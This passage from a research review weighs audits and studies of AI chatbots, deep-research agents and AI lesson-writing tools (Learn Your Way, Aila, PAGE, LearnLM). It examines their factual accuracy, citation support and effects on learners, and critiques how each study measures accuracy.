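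The failed searches were mostly for very local details, and in Hindi they were often for incidents in a single village. This is discouraging for a lesson about a village quarry, especially since a parish website is much harder to find than BBC articles.

Chatbots that scored 88–96% on sound questions scored only 19–70% when the researchers introduced a small factual error into the question. The most susceptible chatbot accepted the false fact 64% of the time. The earlier query about Mary Anning's first dinosaur contains the same kind of error.

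In July 2026, NPR also tested how chatbots handle false premises, working with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The six chatbots tested corrected the story about three-quarters of the time on average. NPR checked only the central facts, so an answer with a wrong date elsewhere could still pass.

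NPR also found that the chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries on search pages did so more often than those results. This comparison is useful to a teacher who would otherwise search by hand, but it doesn't show how the chatbots would have done without search.

In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published a list of 39 major errors by AI models. Over five months, its staff had questioned three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims circulating online, just before publishing their own fact checks. Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. For example, most of the models mistook an AI-generated image of a damaged Ryanair window for a real photograph. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated from its list.

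Full Fact asked the questions again after publishing each fact check, when a correct page was available on the web. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair image now got it right. But two Gemini models still treated a fake picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor. Chatbot answers vary from day to day, so some of these changes might have happened without the new pages.

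Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. This is the error rate per answer, and the rate per claim could be much lower. If each answer made 11 claims and errors were independent, a 4% error rate per claim would produce the same result.

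### Deep-research agents

Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations, much like a lesson-writing system that searches for every section. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions from two public benchmarks. They ran the models in their own agent, so they tested the models behind the commercial products but not the products themselves. For the 11 closed models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims attached to them.

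When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have to combine too many.

Part of the drop could occur because the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation was not meant to support. Longer reports might contain more such sentences. Still, a lesson program has little reason to allow 150 tool calls for a two-page text, and a few searches per section seem safer.

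Other tests of research agents give very different scores. *DeepResearch Bench* uses 100 research tasks to check whether each cited page supports the claim. Scores ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The same paper describes DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, where the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

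*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from the products' own websites and found citation accuracy of 40–80%. It also reports that 97.5% of the statements by Perplexity's deep-research mode had no support in the sources it listed. That figure is probably so high partly because of the method. The ratings of the model used to judge support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62), and the software couldn't read about 15% of the pages.

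Automated audits can also be entirely wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to no identifiable work. A reader's question led to a recheck, and the revised version withdraws the result. The software had garbled references while extracting them from PDFs, which made them look invented.

Even an accurate citation check does not test whether the source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that no current benchmark both traces a claim through its citation to the supporting passage and checks the source's reliability. The misprinted plesiosaur date would therefore pass all the citation checks described here.

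### Audits from 2025

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers and sourcing problems in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). An answer with accurate facts but poor sourcing could count towards the 45%, so that figure is not a rate of false answers.

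*SourceCheckup* (2025) tested whether the sources that models cite support their medical statements. According to Suzgun and colleagues' summary, 30–50% of the statements lacked adequate support. HalluHard found similar rates for newer models with search, but its questions were deliberately difficult, so the newer models may still have improved.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a Tow Center for Digital Journalism test of eight search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Grok-3. The center ran 1,600 queries, each of which gave an excerpt from a news article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools often guessed instead of declining to answer, and some invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites. The paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often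 than the free ones.

The researchers had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. The failures are hard to excuse, although some publishers block AI companies' software from their sites. But the results don't measure general accuracy, because finding the source of a quotation is a different task from answering a question. A tool could do badly on this test and still give the right year for Anning's plesiosaur.

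### What the web contains

Some of the errors in these audits come from outdated web pages. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave old information as current, missed a change in policy, or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The history of a fossil find rarely changes, but a lesson on where a class may collect fossils could easily repeat an old rule.

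A second problem is that many pages can repeat the same falsehood. In NPR's test, Meta AI wrote that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. *Le Point* had not reported this. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread the story from a video that impersonated the magazine. Laboratory tests have shown that one false document can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one, and here several sites seemed to confirm one another. Meta AI warned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

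NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots fail to distinguish credible outlets from AI-generated content farms, sites that use software to publish articles very cheaply and in bulk. Full Fact found that a Gemini model claimed King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Choosing better sources would help in such cases, but it wouldn't fix claims that go beyond what a good source says. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to how well the pages supported the claims.

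Reliable pages may also be missing or hard to find. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Suzgun and colleagues found a similar problem in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but the chatbots found English pages that gave 10–12% and used that figure instead.

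Propagandists are unlikely to target a village quarry, but there may be so few pages about it that a single machine-written travel guide ranks first in search results.

### How audits age

AI companies often reply that auditors test old models or ask unusual questions. Google told Full Fact that its tests had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them later. OpenAI also objected that Full Fact hadn't tested the ordinary ChatGPT product. Google called NPR's questions "rare". These objections have some merit, since two of Full Fact's three Gemini models belonged to an older generation, and few people ask about newly invented propaganda.

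However, when a company retests its product later, the results may be better only because fact checks have since appeared online or because the company has changed how the product handles those particular questions. For example, Microsoft's search engine no longer shows an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR sent to the company. A second audit with the same questions would therefore record an improvement even if the summaries were no better on other questions.

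Unusual questions do not fully explain unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues used popular searches and still found 11% of claims unsupported. However, half of those searches were about sport, where facts can change within hours.

Each round of NewsGuard's chatbot audit used false claims that were current at the time. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35% across ten leading chatbots. Over the same year, chatbots adopted live web search, and the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links the rise in false answers to both changes.

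The figures look less bleak after accounting for refusals. If every answer that didn't repeat the false claim rejected it, the share of correct answers rose from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share repeating a falsehood rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the headline figures suggest. The models and the claims had also changed, so the audit can't show how much of the difference was due to search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate of repeating falsehoods rose from 7% to 17% while Claude's stayed the same.

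NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, when few corrections exist, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. In August 2026, Lin and Blachez reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 24% of the time. These claims came from a single country, and a failure to debunk can include a refusal, so the result isn't evidence of a fall from 35%.

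The BBC's earlier study is also hard to compare with its later one. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists assessed four assistants' answers to 100 news questions and found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The joint study's figure of 45% is lower, but it came from a different project with other broadcasters. Of these repeated audits, only Oumi's compared two versions of one product on the same questions. The newer version gave more correct answers but with weaker support, so a teacher using it would have more trouble confirming the correct ones.

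## Studies of generated lessons, teachers and learners

Studies of AI-generated teaching material mostly measure how clear or engaging it is, or how much students learn from it, and rarely count its false claims. Yahaya, Wan Ngah and colleagues reviewed 26 papers in *AI-Powered Learning Content Generation through Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Improved Accuracy and Personalisation* and report "significant improvements in content factuality". But researchers in this field judge accuracy in very different ways. Some ask teaching experts to rate it, some use an LLM judge, and some count the words an answer shares with a reference answer.

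### Tutor-training lessons with invented references

Lin, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons*, generated lessons for people learning to tutor middle-school maths online. One lesson was about encouraging students to turn on their cameras. A lesson designer picked research articles on each topic, and GPT-4o wrote the lesson from them. A person did the retrieval, so the usual problems with web search shouldn't have affected the result.

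The researchers tried five ways of dividing the work, from one prompt for the whole lesson to a separate prompt for each of its five sections. They used each method on three topics, producing 15 lessons. Two experienced maths tutors scored each lesson against 17 criteria. Lessons written in three steps met an average of 14.7 criteria, while those written in one step met 10.7.

One criterion was whether the references were authentic, and only one of the 15 lessons met it. GPT-4o listed works that didn't exist, even though the articles in its prompt contained real references. One invented reference may have been enough for a lesson to fail, so the share of false references could be much lower than 14 in 15. HalluHard found that newer models with search invent far fewer references. The problem is also easy to avoid, because ordinary code can copy the details of the supplied articles into the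 lesson.

The other 16 criteria included clear writing, useful feedback and a close match with the learning objectives, but none tested whether the lesson's statements were true. Lin and colleagues also didn't generate lessons without the articles, so their study can't show whether retrieval made the lessons more accurate.

### Learn Your Way

Google's Learn Your Way starts with a textbook section instead of a web search. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the section to a target Flesch-Kincaid score for the learner's grade. It then replaces selected examples with ones about the learner's interests, such as basketball or music. The software highlights these replacements so a teacher can see which parts to check. It also makes quizzes, slides and audio lessons from the rewritten text.

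Google tested the system on ten sections from free OpenStax textbooks, on subjects from the Roman economy to the motion of satellites. Three experts in teaching rated each part of the output on several criteria. The accuracy criterion was whether it was "faithful to the source and accurate", which combines groundedness and factuality. The two rarely conflict when the source is a vetted textbook, which is an advantage of textbooks over the open web.

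Learn Your Way as a whole scored above 0.90 on every criterion. Experts gave 1 point for full agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement, and output with "minor inaccuracies" could still earn 0.5. An accuracy score of 0.90 could therefore mean that a fifth of the ratings noted small errors or omissions. The raters were experts in teaching and may not have known enough about satellites or the immune system to notice a subtle mistake.

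One of Google's own examples seems to contain such a mistake. For a learner who likes soccer, the system explains markets through the buying and selling of players, and it treats a player's market value as the player's income. The buying club pays the transfer fee to the selling club, and the player's wages are separate. A soccer fan might notice the error, but a learner who is new to economics could come away confused about what determines income.

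Google also ran a learning experiment with 60 students aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area. Half studied a chapter on the adolescent brain with Learn Your Way and half read it in an ordinary PDF reader. The Learn Your Way group scored higher on a test immediately afterwards and on another three days later (p = 0.03 for both). Everyone in that group had used the built-in quizzes, which the PDF group didn't have. The quizzes alone could explain the higher scores, since practice questions are known to improve memory.

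Of the students who used Learn Your Way, 93% wanted to use it again, compared with 67% for the PDF reader. A companion paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025), discloses that Google funded the research and took part in its design, analysis and writing. Neither the test scores nor the survey measured how many errors the adapted text contained.

### Aila

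Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body in the UK, offers teachers a free lesson-planning assistant called Aila. According to Oak's official description, *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, the tool searches Oak's lessons for similar ones and shows them to the teacher. Oak's library has about 13,000 resources, written and checked by specialist teachers. Aila can also base a new lesson on an existing one and tell the model to stay within that lesson's content. The teacher then edits the plan step by step.

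Clark, Dowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auto-Evaluation* how Oak checks the results. GPT-4o scores each lesson on 24 criteria, including whether the answers to its questions are factual. To test GPT-4o's scoring, 19 teachers rated 311 multiple-choice questions from 1 to 5 on a different criterion, whether the wrong options were similar enough to the right one to be challenging. GPT-4o gave the same score as the teacher for 19% of the questions, and for 27% after Clark and colleagues improved its instructions.

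Most of the disagreements arose because GPT-4o was stricter than the teachers. This is the safer kind of error, since a strict judge sends more questions back for review. But the comparison covered whether wrong options were tempting, which is a matter of taste. It is therefore almost no evidence of how well GPT-4o detects false statements in Oak's lessons, which depends on knowledge.

Clark and colleagues also write that retrieval from a high-quality library can raise accuracy from 67% to 92%, citing a government report. The source is probably *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024), which describes a prototype that finds errors in pupils' work and gives feedback. If so, the figure does not measure the accuracy of generated lessons and is not evidence about Aila.

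A randomised trial in autumn 2025 tested whether Aila saves teachers time. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, 464 teachers of children aged 7 to 11 took part. Those in the Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week on planning, 49 minutes less than the other group. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources to be no worse than the other group's.

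That result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about accuracy. Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons, and that the comparison group could use other AI tools. Unless the judges looked mainly at lessons made with Aila, most of the material they compared was made without it. The Aila group's resources could also have contained a few more factual errors and still been judged no worse overall, if they were better in other ways.

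At 30 seconds per claim, the 49 minutes saved would be enough to check only about two of the 30 passages in the earlier example, where each child in a class gets a different text.

Teachers may also feel that they don't need to check generated lessons. One told Oak National Academy, "I have faith in [Aila]", because it draws on Oak's materials. That is a sensible reason to trust the retrieved lessons but a weaker one to trust sentences that the model adds or rewrites, and teachers can't always tell which those are in a finished lesson.

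### Questions about a maths textbook

Question answering is easier to test than lesson writing because each question can have a reference answer. The 2026 conference paper *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering on a Math Textbook*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, used 477 questions about an undergraduate textbook. GPT-4o mini wrote a question and an answer for each page, and two of the researchers removed the poor ones. Two models then answered the questions with and without pages from the book.

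The F1 score combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer.

| Model | F1 without retrieval | Best F1 with retrieval | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.475 | 0.552 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.276 | 0.384 | 39% |

Retrieval helped the weaker model more, as theory would predict, but Qwen with the textbook still scored lower than GPT-4o mini without it. Part of that difference may reflect style, because GPT-4o mini also wrote the reference answers and its wording would naturally be similar to theirs.

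Word overlap is also a poor measure of truth, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If the reference answer is "Every subset of a finite set is finite", the false answer "Every subset of a finite set is infinite" matches seven of its eight words and scores 0.88. The correct answer "If a set is finite, all its subsets are too" scores only 0.44. The gains in the table therefore show that the answers came closer to the book's wording. They probably also became more accurate, but by an unknown amount.

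The results for the search itself are more useful. The best method ranked the right page first for 68.6% of questions and in the top five for 95.8%. When it ranked the wrong page first, that page was usually in the same chapter as the right one. These figures are probably a little high, because the questions shared 72% of their words with the pages they came from, and real students would word their questions differently. Still, finding a fact in one textbook is clearly easier than finding an obscure one on the web.

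Attempts to improve on simple retrieval mostly failed. When GPT-4o mini reordered the five best pages, the share of questions for which the right page ranked first fell to 59.3%, and the model sometimes listed pages that the search hadn't returned. GraphRAG, a more elaborate method that first builds a network of the concepts in the book, passed about 47,000 tokens to the model for each question, compared with 3,700 for five retrieved pages. Its answers were no better.

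Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, generated answers to real questions from middle-school maths students. Survey respondents preferred answers that drew on an open textbook, but not when the answers stuck too closely to its content. A developer who tunes a lesson-writing model on users' ratings could therefore end up with less grounded text. This may do little harm in maths, since a model can explain fractions correctly without a source. It is riskier in local history, where the model's additions are much more likely to be wrong.

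### How adapting a text can make it false

A lesson writer can also introduce errors while rewriting a correct source. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, classified such errors by whether the simpler version adds, omits or changes information. They found these errors both in the output of the models of the time and in the standard collections of simplified text that researchers use to train and test them. A model trained on these collections may learn to make the same errors.

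Newer models write far better prose but still tend to overstate. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Summaries by several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, gave broader conclusions than the originals in 26–73% of cases. A typical overgeneralisation turns "the drug helped the patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". Asking for accuracy in the prompt didn't solve the problem.

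The same thing can happen when a program simplifies a sentence about fossils for a grade 4 reader. The table shows a correct sentence and two possible rewrites, with their Flesch-Kincaid grade levels.

| Version | FKGL | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "An animal may become a fossil if mud buries its body soon after it dies." | 7.6 | yes |
| "When an animal dies, it turns into a fossil." | 5.0 | no |
| "Most dead animals rot. If mud buries one quickly, it may turn into a fossil." | 3.9 | yes |

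The second version drops the condition about mud and turns a possibility into a certainty. It is false, because most dead animals rot or get eaten. A program that measures only reading level would rate it an improvement, because its score is closer to the target. A check on names and numbers would also miss the error, because the sentence contains neither.

The third version keeps the condition, has the same number of words as the original and comes even closer to grade 4. A sentence can therefore be made simpler without becoming less accurate. A developer could write code that flags any rewrite that drops words such as "if", "may", "some" and "most" from the source. It would raise some false alarms, but it would catch the second version.

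Personalisation adds a different risk because the model has to invent a link between the subject and the learner. Sun and colleagues found that facts about the user can lead a model to wrong answers. An analogy can also be wrong even when every fact in it is right, and fact checkers handle analogies badly. If a lesson compares a layer of mud to a goalkeeper protecting a net, no web page will confirm or contradict the comparison, but a child may draw false conclusions from it.

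### PAGE and the problem with ranking

PAGE, a system from Tsinghua University in China, adapts university course material to a student's subject and hobbies. Lim, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2025) describe how it interviews the student, searches the web for material that links the course topic with the student's interests, and makes at most two small changes to each segment, leaving the core concepts unchanged. In their test, it ran about eight searches for each 300-word sample and collected about 43 documents.

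Lim and colleagues also ran PAGE without search, using the same model, DeepSeek-R1. Few studies of teaching material make this comparison. Five experts in teaching and instructional design ranked different versions of 60 samples without knowing where each version came from. The researchers converted the rankings into scores, and the middle column gives the score for "instructional accuracy", which covers factual correctness and completeness.

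| Version | Accuracy score | Implied average rank out of five |
|---|---|---|
| PAGE, with search | 77.8 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI o1, with search | 57.1 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o, with search | 55.9 | 3.2 |
| Original text by teachers | 55.5 | 3.2 |
| PAGE's model, without search | 53.7 | 3.3 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that retrieval is crucial for factual trustworthiness. Their scores don't support such a strong claim, because they show only how the experts ranked the versions. In each of the study's six categories, the five scores average 60, as they would if first place earned 100 points, second place 80, and so on down to 20 for last place. That average would be the same whether the versions had no errors or many. The 24-point gap between PAGE with and without search therefore can't be converted into a number of false claims.

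The experts also rated PAGE above the teachers' original text for accuracy, which is another reason to doubt the accuracy scores. PAGE starts from that text and keeps its core concepts, so it can hardly be much more accurate. The experts may have rewarded PAGE for the extra detail it found, which counts towards completeness. PAGE came first in all six categories, so they may also have given higher marks for accuracy to the version they liked best overall.

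Lim and colleagues tried PAGE with 40 university students. The tutoring software ran for a semester, but each student took part in only one session of about an hour. Half received personalised material and the other half received the original. The personalised group did better on a test written by the instructors and found the material more stimulating.

Students also rated the personalised lesson as more dependable, meaning more accurate and reliable. An arts student said its explanation of the statistics seemed to be adapted to their lack of maths. That is a good reason to find a lesson helpful, but it isn't evidence that the lesson is accurate. If personalisation makes students trust a text more without making it more accurate, they may be less likely to question its errors.

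### Five errors in 3,617 tutoring messages

The lowest error rate in any of these studies comes from a trial in five UK secondary schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi. A model called LearnLM drafted chat messages to students aged 13 to 15. A qualified teacher read every draft and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it. The teachers approved 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts unchanged.

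Afterwards, the teachers looked for factual errors and found five, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one, the model gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. Another contained the Chinese word for "triangle". In the other three, the model mixed up details of the exercise or the student's answer, for example by asking for three numbers instead of two.

The true number may be higher, because the review apparently covered only the 926 drafts the teachers had changed. It wouldn't have found errors in drafts they approved by mistake. But even if the teachers had missed as many errors as they caught, the rate would be only 0.3%.

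These messages gave the model far fewer chances to make mistakes than a lesson would. Many contained hardly any factual claims. For example, one message was "Still not quite there. Think carefully about subtracting a negative." The developers had told the model to keep its messages short and to ask questions rather than give answers. The prompt already contained the exercise, the student's answer, the correct solution and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding, and the model didn't have to find or choose sources. Maths exercises also have definite answers that a teacher can check quickly.

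A lesson drafted from the web has none of these advantages. Even if each claim in a 60-claim lesson were no more likely to be wrong than one of these messages, about 8% of lessons would contain an error. The real figure is likely to be much higher.

After a supervised session with LearnLM, students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so chance could explain it. Because a teacher approved every message, the trial doesn't show how well the model would teach alone.

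### Why learning gains can hide errors

Better test results don't prove that a text is accurate. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students who had used AI did better on a test taken without it straight afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage faded for students who had the AI write for them. These results include any harm from mistakes in the AI's answers, so the benefits must have outweighed that harm on average, but a student could still have learned some false facts among mostly true ones.

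Few tests are precise enough to detect the effect of one false fact in a lesson. In the chatbot experiment by Li and colleagues, planted errors lowered participants' success rate on related problems by about 35 percentage points. If 4% of a lesson's claims are false, each lowers scores on related questions by the same amount, and a test covers all the claims evenly, the average score falls by only 1.4 points (0.04 × 35). An experiment with 30 students in each group, like Google's, couldn't detect such a small drop. A modest gain from better examples or quizzes would more than cancel it out.

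Evidence about younger learners is especially limited. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 20 of more than 800 papers relevant to schools. None of those 20 measured effects on school students in the United States. Many studies involved adults, and many lasted a single session.

Researchers have to plant errors to measure how well teachers and learners notice them, because otherwise they don't know how many were missed. The LearnLM trial had no planted errors, so it can't show what share of the model's errors the teachers caught. The adults in Li and colleagues' experiment had about a 15% chance of reporting a planted error, and a nine-year-old would probably do worse.

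At that rate, an error is much more likely to be reported if many people read the same text. If 30 readers each have an independent 15% chance of reporting an error, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. If each child gets a different passage, the chance for any given error is 15%. With a 2% chance per child, which may be more realistic for a primary class, the figures are 45% for a shared passage and 2% for a personal one.

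A teacher can recover some of this protection by personalising for small groups. Using six passages, each for five children with similar interests, would raise the chance of catching an error from 15% to 56%, or from 2% to 10% at the lower rate. The teacher would also have 300 claims to check instead of 1,500.
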